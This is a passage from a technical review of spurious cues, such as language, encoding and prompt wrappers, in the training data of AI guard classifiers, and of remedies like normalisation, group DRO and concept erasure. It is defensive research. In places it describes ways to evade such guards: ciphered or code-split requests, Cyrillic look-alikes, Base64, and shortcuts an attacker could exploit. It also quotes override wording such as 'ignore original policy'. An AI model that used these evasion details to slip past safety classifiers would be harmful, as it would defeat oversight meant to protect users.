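Sharma and colleagues ran two relevant ablations. In the first, using more kinds of alteration generally let the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive limit. In the second, removing the synthetic harmless examples and keeping only the fixed collections of harmless text made the classifiers much worse at catching attacks under that limit. The second result supports careful coverage of harmless topics, but neither experiment tested the effect of altering only one class.

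The classifiers also did well on unfamiliar surface forms. In a test of 5,681 attacks that used techniques and alterations absent from the training data, the chatbot blocked 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. Because every prompt was an attack, the test can't show whether the classifiers learned to flag unusual forms regardless of meaning. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, so they don't flag text indiscriminately, but they may still flag harmless encoded text, which is probably rare in that traffic.

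One observation suggests that benign twins can be too similar to attacks. Sharma and colleagues excluded an automated attack generator's output from their later system because the "benign" examples it also produced were so close to the harmful categories that they added noise. Twins help only if their labels are correct, and HaloGuard's developers, who also risked mislabeled twins, used a language model to reject or rewrite any that had drifted into practical instructions for causing harm.

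#### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained their systems on synthetic data made with the 2025 method and did not explain further how they altered the harmless examples. Their main changes were a classifier that assesses the chatbot's answer together with the user's request, and a probe that uses little compute to screen all conversations before a larger model checks the suspicious ones. The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

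Cunningham and colleagues also found that the policy on ciphers helped catch requests hidden in computer code. Some attackers scattered a request across pieces of code and told the chatbot to reassemble it. The reassembled text often looked like a cipher, so the classifier could catch it once the chatbot began to answer. The team lists synthetic data aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless text as future work, which suggests that its existing data doesn't cover that boundary as thoroughly as the team would like.

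The table compares the training data of the three projects.

| | *HaloGuard 1.0* | *SingGuard-NSFA* | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless counterparts | One for each harmful subcategory | Generated together with risky examples | Separate harmless categories |
| Translation of harmless text | Same languages as harmful text | Languages chosen at random for both classes | Not specified |
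| Encoded harmless text | Same encodings as harmful text | Included in published examples | Ciphers flagged whatever they say |
| Ablation of surface matching | None | None | None |

### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that after single words are balanced, the problem returns in combinations of words. The same objection applies to surface forms, and the number of combinations grows quickly. HaloGuard's 46 translated languages, 31 mechanical alterations and 60 attack patterns would make 85,560 combinations, or 171,120 with both labels. Spread evenly, its 1.26 million prompts would provide about seven examples of each combination with each label, before any division by topic.

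Pairing partly answers this objection. Developers don't have to collect examples of every combination to keep the data balanced, because a combination with no examples has no correlation with the label. But the classifier then has to generalise to that combination from the others, and the data doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

Their second objection is that fully balancing the data removes useful information. In the earlier invented traffic, encoding was 40 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and a classifier trained on balanced data would ignore that difference. This may be acceptable for a guard model. Operators who want to use the evidence can measure encoding separately and add it to the score with its own weight. They can change that weight when attackers change their habits, which is harder to do with a weight learned by the classifier.

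Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models richer context, letting them abstain when they are unsure, and relying less on large fine-tuning datasets. Their argument is strongest against attempts to balance every word. Developers of a guard model can focus on the languages, encodings and formats that people can change without changing their request, which is a much shorter list.

#### Mixed results for counterfactual data

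Training on edited examples has not always improved models. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared datasets of similar size to test whether edited examples were more useful than the same number of ordinary ones. They found that the edits sometimes made models less robust.

Joshi and He (2022) proposed an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Editors tend to make the same few kinds of change, so a classifier trained on their edits learns the features they changed and may neglect other equally valid features. The edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut, for instance if people usually create a contradiction by adding "not".

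HaloGuard's twins could have a similar weakness. The developers defined each twin using four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. If such names are more common in the benign prompts than in the harmful ones, a classifier could learn to treat requests that mention a statute as safe, and an attacker could exploit that. Harmful prompts with research and educational pretexts should reduce the risk, but the developers don't report testing this.

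#### Artefacts of generated text

Language models wrote most of the data for all three projects, and generated text has its own stylistic patterns. HaloGuard's developers found that the generated prompts were too clean and usually longer than requested, so they used real prompts as style examples and asked for shorter texts than they wanted.

Translation also introduced errors into the data. When asked for a Swahili translation, one model wrote a refusal in Swahili, which entered the data with the label "harmless". Another model repeated words in loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers added filters for both problems. If such errors are more common in one class, a classifier can learn to predict the label from them, just as Bricken and colleagues' classifier used formatting instructions that appeared mostly in harmless artificial prompts.

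Quality checks can also introduce a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their intent. They didn't check the harmless ones, reasoning that a softened harmless request is still harmless, but the harmful translations may then be more precise on average. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks had found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Leaving it on would have removed nearly all the harmful Amharic prompts and made Amharic look safe.

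#### Cues that nobody thought to balance

Developers can balance only the features they have listed, and a list of languages and encodings would omit words such as "execute" and "display", as well as the names of statutes. To look for missed features, developers can train a word-counting classifier, which takes little compute, on some of the finished pairs and test it on the rest. If it can distinguish the harmful texts from their harmless counterparts, its most heavily weighted words may be spurious cues. Some of these words will be legitimate cues, because changing a text's purpose requires changing its wording, so a person still has to judge which ones an attacker could copy.

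Another check is to leave one surface form out of training entirely, then test the classifier on harmful and harmless texts in that form. Sharma and colleagues tested only harmful texts this way. Applying the same alterations to harmless requests would complete the test.

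## Changing the input, the training objective or the model

Developers who can't balance their training data, or who missed a spurious feature when balancing it, can still preprocess the input text, change the training objective or modify the model itself.

### Normalising and decoding the text

Normalisation converts the many ways of writing a character into one. A typical system works in four steps:

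1. Unicode compatibility normalisation turns bold mathematical letters, full-width letters and superscripts into plain characters. It leaves Cyrillic letters alone, because they belong to a real alphabet.
2. A table of look-alikes replaces Cyrillic "а" with Latin "a", and so on.
3. A second table turns leetspeak digits back into letters.
4. Decoders try Base64 and other common encodings on any string that fits the format.

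Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a system of this kind that they had built in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. Its rule engine handles seven encodings and produces four views of each input: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case. It then checks 93 patterns against all four. Because normalisation can destroy information, keeping the original allows the engine to match patterns that need the original characters.

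On 5,000 test texts, the rule engine alone caught 61% of the malicious ones and flagged 6% of the benign ones. The audit's comparison of three system configurations doesn't isolate the effect of the extra views. The engine flagged only 449 of the 826 malicious texts that contained the word "ignore" in percent-encoding, a format it can decode, which suggests that decoding has limits. Either the decoder failed or one suspicious word wasn't enough to trigger the rules.

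Extra views also give harmless text more chances to match a pattern. If each view had a false-positive rate of 2% and the errors were independent, four views would flag 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of harmless texts. Real views overlap heavily, so the true figure would be between 2% and 7.8%.

#### What normalisation destroys

Each of the four steps can damage ordinary writing:

| Original | After normalisation | Problem |
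|---|---|---|
| 10² | 102 | A superscript becomes an ordinary digit |
| Spanish "años" ("years") | "anos" ("anuses") | The system deletes accents |
| Russian "сор" ("litter") | "cop" | Every letter has a Latin look-alike |
| Russian "хлеб" ("bread") | "xлeб" | Only two of the four letters have one |

The last row is the most awkward because the mapping turns a genuine Russian word into a mixture of two alphabets, which many filters treat as a sign of obfuscation. A safer rule is to map look-alikes only in words that already mix alphabets. That protects Russian, but an attacker could evade it by writing "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters.

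Decoders make similar mistakes. The eight-letter word "Password" is a valid Base64 string but decodes to nonsense, so the system has to check whether the decoded result looks like text. For these reasons, it is better to add the normalised text alongside the original than to overwrite the original.

Normalising characters also leaves a text's layout and framing unchanged. About two thirds of the texts in the audited test set were inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a fake record of a tool call, and each wrapper appeared with only one label. A rule that matched only the four wrappers labelled malicious detected 73% of all malicious texts with no false positives, which was better than the 93 patterns did.

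The full system also seems to have responded to the wrappers. It flagged 21.2% of benign texts on their own and 3.2% of the same texts inside the benign wrapper, counting texts it either blocked or referred to a person. The share of malicious texts flagged rose from 86.0% on their own to 98.0% inside malicious wrappers, which is less surprising because those wrappers contain phrases such as "ignore original policy".

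### Translation and byte-level models

Translating every text into English before classification removes the language cue if the developers also translate the training data. Otherwise, the training data will not contain the slightly odd English that machine translation produces, which creates another distribution shift when the classifier is used.

Translating the input works only if the translation preserves whatever determines the label. HaloGuard's developers found that translation models sometimes refuse harmful prompts. In live use, a refusal could replace a dangerous request with a polite sentence that a guard model would classify as harmless, so the system has to treat a failed translation as a separate outcome. Mistranslation can also hide a harmful request, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Translation also loses information that some tasks need, such as the force of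 a slur with no English equivalent.

A byte-level model has no tokenizer and instead reads the bytes in which a computer stores the text, one at a time. The misspelling "braed" differs from "bread" in only two of these bytes, whereas a tokenizer might split the two words into completely different pieces.

Reading text as bytes should help with typos and inserted spaces, but it helps less with other alterations. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, a Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. "Bread" with a Cyrillic "е" and "а" therefore has seven bytes instead of five, and the model still has to learn that the two spellings mean the same thing. Base64 changes nearly every byte. Hindi letters take three bytes each, so Hindi text produces long sequences that take more computation to process.

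A byte-level model loses less of the meaning of obfuscated text, but a skewed dataset needs a different remedy. If every Cyrillic look-alike in training appears in text labelled "harmful", a byte-level model can detect those characters as easily as a token-based model can and learn to associate them with that label.

### Rewriting texts to remove their style

Rewriting texts with a language model can remove cues that no character table covers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested this on misinformation detectors across 16 datasets. They first used a language model to add a style cue to the texts, then reversed the cue's association with the label between training and testing. To remove such cues, they had a language model rewrite every text before both training and use. One version paraphrased the text, another summarised it, and a third made the suspected cue neutral,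 for example by neutralising the sentiment.

The table gives average accuracy for a small classifier on top of an unchanged BERT model, which scored 78.1% without any added cue.

| Added cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
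| Author's apparent age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

The cue pointed to the wrong answer in the test, so an accuracy of 7% means that the classifier almost always followed it. Rewriting the text recovered much of the loss, but the best result for sentiment was only 40%. Paraphrasing worked well against vocabulary cues but badly against sentiment cues, presumably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the sentiment. In a further test on one dataset with a related model, DeBERTa, accuracy was 44.8% after neutralising the sentiment, 58.0% after summarising, and 69.2% after doing one and then the other.

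In the last row, rewriting had little to remove and lowered accuracy by about two points. Human judges could hardly tell which age the language model had tried to imitate, so the cue was weak. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes changes whether a text is true.

Three detectors with built-in methods against bias also lost most of their accuracy, scoring between 6.8% and 17.0% on the first three cues. Two of them beat the BERT classifier on all three, by at most about nine points. Rewriting improved all three detectors on these cues.

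The main danger of rewriting a guard model's input is that the original wording may be part of the offence. For example, a summary of an email could leave out the hidden instruction that makes it an attack. The rewriting model may also refuse, as Wan and colleagues' model often did when asked to rewrite misinformation in the voice of a particular age or gender. If refusals appear mostly with false texts, they give the classifier a new cue to the label.

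### Weighting the groups

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. For one example, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and L_g is the average loss on group g. Each group combines a label with a surface feature. Suppose a guard model has 10,000 training texts in four groups, and training could end with either of two rules:

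| Group | Texts | Loss if it follows language | Loss if it follows meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Spanish | 4,900 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Harmless, English | 4,900 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Harmful, English | 100 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, Spanish | 100 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Average over texts | | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Worst group | | 3.00 | 0.30 |

Standard training prefers the language rule because its average loss is lower. Group DRO prefers the meaning rule, since 0.30 is far below 3.00.

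In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. One common update multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the four weights start at 0.25, η is 1 and the classifier follows language, one update gives the two small groups 95% of the total weight, although they contain 2% of the texts. Real training uses a much smaller η, so the weights change gradually.

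#### Why early stopping mattered

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran the method's best-known test on text in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and formed six groups by combining the three labels with the presence or absence of negation. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

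At first, group DRO made almost no difference. When the models were trained to convergence, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with group DRO. Both models fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest group, and the errors appeared only on new examples. Training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, so group DRO had little left to reduce.

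With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for standard training, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (81.4% compared with 82.8%). Because small groups lose more accuracy on new data, Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. In MultiNLI, this term is about 6.7 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

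Group DRO still lets the classifier use a surface feature such as Base64 as evidence, as long as no group's loss is too high. This is an advantage when the feature carries real information. The method works poorly when no classifier could do well on one of the groups. If the harmless Amharic examples are badly translated, or the model can't process Amharic, that group's loss stays high and training keeps giving it more weight and the other groups less.

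#### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training text by group can be very expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a way to guess the groups:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with enough regularisation that it doesn't memorise the data.
2. Collect the set E of training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier, multiplying the loss on those examples by λ.

The second classifier therefore minimises

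Σ (loss on examples outside E) + λ × Σ (loss on examples in E)

In the table above, a classifier that follows language misclassifies exactly the 200 texts in the two small groups. With λ = 49, these texts together count as much as the other 9,800. But E would also contain any mislabelled texts, and the method would give those 49 times the weight too. If language predicted the label perfectly, the language rule would make no mistakes in training, so there would be no texts to upweight.

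#### A newer comparison

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with many others on toxic comments and language inference. It takes the figures for most older methods from a 2023 benchmark. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for BERT.

| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst |
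|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.3% | 64.3% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 83.3% | 69.6% | 81.7% | 68.5% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| SCER, the new method | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

Just Train Twice barely improved on standard training for toxic comments. The new method had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but it led the next best method by less than a percentage point on each, which is within the variation between runs. Simple resampling came close to it on CivilComments. Every method in the table that raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments also lowered average accuracy, so some of the gain may come from labelling more comments toxic. Progressive data expansion, which is not in the table, enlarges the training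 set step by step. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 71.5% and average accuracy from 85.4% to 86.3%.

Park and colleagues also helped every method somewhat by choosing the final version of each classifier by its worst-group accuracy. This choice required group labels, even for methods that train without them.

### Penalising the cue during training

#### Product of experts

In a product of experts, a small model that receives only the suspected cue learns alongside the main classifier. Training multiplies their probabilities:

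p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_cue(y | cue)

After training, the developers discard the small model and use the main one alone.

The same 10,000 texts show why this works. The small model learns that language gives the right label 98% of the time. Before the main model favours either label, the combined error is 0.02 on each of the 9,800 texts where language is right and 0.98 on each of the 200 exceptions, which comes to 196 for each group. The two groups push the main model equally hard in opposite directions on language, so it gains nothing by learning that cue. Meaning gives the right label in both groups, so the model still gains by learning to use it. The most successful retraining in *UNMASK* followed the same principle.

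Developers who don't know what the cue is sometimes train a weak model and hope that it learns the cue. Chew and colleagues cite evidence that no single size of weak model reliably works. A model that is too weak misses the cue, while one that is too strong also learns the task, and training then puts less pressure on the main model to learn the task.

Discarding the small model also discards any legitimate information in the cue. The word "kill", for example, gives some information about a request even on its own. An operator could instead keep the small model's score and give it a lower weight.

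#### Consistency between versions of a text

A consistency penalty applies when developers can produce an altered version x̃ of each text x:

loss on x + λ × (s(x) − s(x̃))²

The score s is in log-odds. If a request scores 2.0 nats in English and 3.5 in Spanish, the penalty is λ(3.5 − 2.0)² = 2.25λ. The ordinary loss has to remain large enough to stop the classifier from giving every text the same score.

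The method's main advantage is that the pairs don't need labels. A team could translate a million unlabelled requests from real traffic and train the classifier to give each request and its translation the same score. But the penalty is appropriate only if the alteration preserves the meaning. If the translator drops a threat, the penalty trains the classifier to ignore it.

#### Matching the scores of different groups

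Often developers have no pairs, only separate collections of English and Spanish texts. Veitch and colleagues derived penalties for this situation from their definition of counterfactual invariance. One version compares texts that have the same label y:

average loss + λ × Σ over y of distance(scores of Spanish texts with label y, scores of English texts with label y)

A usual choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

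Whether to compare texts within each label depends on how the correlation arose. In the earlier invented test set, a guard that treated Portuguese and English identically still flagged a larger share of the Portuguese requests, because a larger share of them were harmful. A penalty that ignored labels would push the guard to flag similar shares in both languages, which it could do only by missing harmful Portuguese requests or flagging harmless English ones. A penalty that compared texts only within each label would not change this guard.

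The comparison by Park and colleagues includes a related penalty that makes a model's internal features more similar across groups. It raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI slightly, to 69.1%, but lowered it on CivilComments from 63.7% to 54.5%.

SCER, the method that came out on top in that comparison, uses averages of activations. It defines a spurious direction as the difference between surface forms within one label, and a core direction as the difference between labels within one surface form. Training then penalises a classifier whose weights point along the spurious direction and rewards one whose weights point along the core direction. In a simplified model where only two of the four groups appear in training, the worst-group error is

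Φ(½ × spurious term − ½ × core term)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a core term of 3, reducing the spurious term from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 15.9% to 6.7%. SCER needs the same group labels as group DRO, so it doesn't solve the problem of obtaining them.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that a biased model has already learned the right features but weights them badly. Developers collect a held-out set with the same number of examples from each group, then train a new last layer on it while keeping the other layers frozen. This takes little computing power and needs group labels only for the held-out set.

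Earlier work had reported that last-layer retraining could help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Their tests did not support their first explanation, which involved how features cluster late in training. They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, from small groups 5% as large as the big ones to groups of equal size. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

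On CivilComments, a model with a retrained last layer did about as well on the worst group as a model trained from the start on data with the same balance. So the gain comes from the balanced data, and the two-stage procedure mainly makes that data easier to use. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out groups approached equal size, so exact balance isn't always best.

Balance is also hard to achieve when some groups are small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used image classifiers, the smallest of four groups in one dataset had 93 examples, so balancing the groups left only 372 for retraining. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that the method scales badly to several cues, because each new cue divides the groups again.

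Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) is meant to work without group labels. It weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one at p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works by balancing the groups indirectly.

Zhou and colleagues tested AFR and two methods, A2R and CR, that first select the part of a text that justifies the label. The table gives macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on restaurant and business reviews, first with the training correlation intact and then with it reversed.

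| Cue | BERT | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming a country or a city | 0.65 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.38 | 0.64 → 0.35 |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.28 |

The place names barely affected A2R, probably because it selects whole sentences and could leave out the one containing the place name. The style cue affected every sentence, so A2R could not exclude it and did worse than plain BERT. Language also affects every sentence, so selecting parts of a text is unlikely to stop a classifier from relying on it.

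### Staying close to the pretrained model

Fine-tuning can pull a neutral word such as "movie" towards words such as "disappointing" in a model's activations. Chew and colleagues therefore tried to keep the model close to its state before fine-tuning. One version adds a penalty on changes to the weights:

loss + λ × Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i. Another penalises changes in each token's activation. A third freezes the model and trains only the final classifier, and a fourth freezes it but adds a few trainable vectors to the input.

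RoBERTa was trained on the biased Amazon reviews described earlier, in which "movie" appeared only in negative reviews and "book" only in positive ones. It was tested on reviews that contained at least one of these words, but in which the words were not correlated with sentiment.

| Training | Accuracy with the correlation | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
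| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen model with trainable input vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining on unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data only | 94.8% | 95.6% |

On toxic comments, where "people" was the planted cue, the weight penalty raised accuracy on test data without the correlation from 50.3% to 80.9%. The method does not require the cue or the groups to be identified in advance.

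The method assumes that the cue is harmless in the original model, as "movie" and "book" were, but language was not harmless in the LessWrong study. Probes on unchanged models followed language because it already produced a large difference in activations. Keeping the model unchanged would preserve that difference, so the penalty is more promising for individual words than for languages or encodings.

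### Erasing a direction from the activations

Concept erasure removes the cue from the activations before the final classifier receives them. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the cue, each activation x becomes

x − (x · v)v

Afterwards, no activation has any component along v, so a linear classifier can't use that direction.

In the earlier example of Spanish code and English prose, the language vector was (4, 1) and the code vector was (1, 2). Erasing the language direction changes the code vector to about (−0.41, 1.65). A probe trained on what remains will follow code, but the code vector has lost 42% of its squared length because the two vectors overlapped. The share lost is the square of the cosine between them, and that cosine is 0.65 here. With the average cosines of 0.30 and 0.34 that Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured between harm and language features in Llama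 and Qwen, the loss would be about 9% to 12%. With their highest value of 0.57, it would be 32%.

How developers estimate the direction matters even more. If they subtract the average of the English texts from the average of the Spanish ones in the skewed training set, the resulting direction combines language and code, and erasing it would remove the whole average difference between the two classes. They need to compare English and Spanish texts with the same label, or use translations of neutral sentences unrelated to the task.

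Erasure did not help when Fomin removed 16 directions that identified a prompt's source dataset, because those directions also carried information about attacks. Erasure is more likely to work on a cue that developers can vary without changing anything else, such as language. Even then, they would have to erase several directions from a guard that covers many languages, and a non-linear classifier might still recover the language from what remains.

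### Larger guards that read a policy

Developers can also avoid training on a skewed dataset by giving a prompted guard model a written policy. In Wan and colleagues' tests, two language models prompted to detect misinformation lost at most 10.6% of their accuracy under any of the added cues, while the trained detectors lost most of theirs to vocabulary, tone and sentiment cues. But without those cues, the prompted models were only 53.9% and 58.8% accurate, compared with around 80% for the trained ones. Because the prompted models weren't trained on the dataset, they learned neither its spurious cues nor its useful patterns.

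Larger models may narrow that gap. In LinguaGuardBench, the error rates of the most capable guards hardly changed when the user's request was in another language. Naming the intended feature in the prompt before training also helped fine-tuned classifiers.

The audit of the layered defence found some practical drawbacks. The defence sent about a third of requests to a small Llama 3 model, which took 2.5 seconds per request, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the rest of the system. Of the 90 requests that this model judged harmless, 57 were benign, compared with 49 of the 1,492 that it caused the system to block, so its verdicts were informative. But in 23 of 360 sets of identical texts, it gave different verdicts on different copies.

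A written policy can also specify how the guard should treat a surface feature. It might require the guard to decode Base64 and judge the decoded text, or to refer anything it can't decode to a person.

### What each remedy requires in advance

The remedies differ most in what developers must already know.

| Remedy | Cue known? | Group labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, decoding, translation | Yes | No |
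| Paraphrasing or summarising | No | No |
| Group DRO, SCER | Yes | For all training texts |
| Just Train Twice | No | For a small validation set |
| Product of experts | Usually | No, but the cue must be measurable |
| Consistency penalty | Yes, and developers must be able to change it | No |
| Matching scores within each label | Yes | For all training texts |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | For a held-out set |
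| Staying close to the pretrained model | No | No |
| Concept erasure | Yes | For the texts used to find the direction |
| Policy-reading guard | No | No |

Group labels are easy to get for languages and encodings, because a program can identify most of them. Tone and dialect are harder to label, and labelling errors can make the trained classifier less accurate. In an experiment by Park and colleagues on coloured digits, a program guessed the groups. Group DRO reached an average accuracy of 68.2% when more than 95% of the guesses were right, and 54.6% when about 70% were.

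Remedies that need no knowledge of the cue are attractive for surface forms that nobody has anticipated, but the main experiments on text mostly used the same cue in training and testing. The place-name experiment by Zhou and colleagues is a partial exception, because its test reviews named countries and cities that never appeared in training. BERT still relied on these names, having learned the categories rather than a specific list. This suggests that a guard trained to treat text in five foreign languages as suspect might treat a sixth the same way.

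Park and colleagues also removed one pairing of digit class and colour from the training data, again using coloured digits. This resembles training a guard without any harmless requests in Base64. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for standard training, 16.3% for resampling, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect rule would have scored only about 75%. Resampling can't create examples of the missing group, but SCER can estimate the effect of colour from the label that still has both colours and discourage the classifier from using colour for the other label too.
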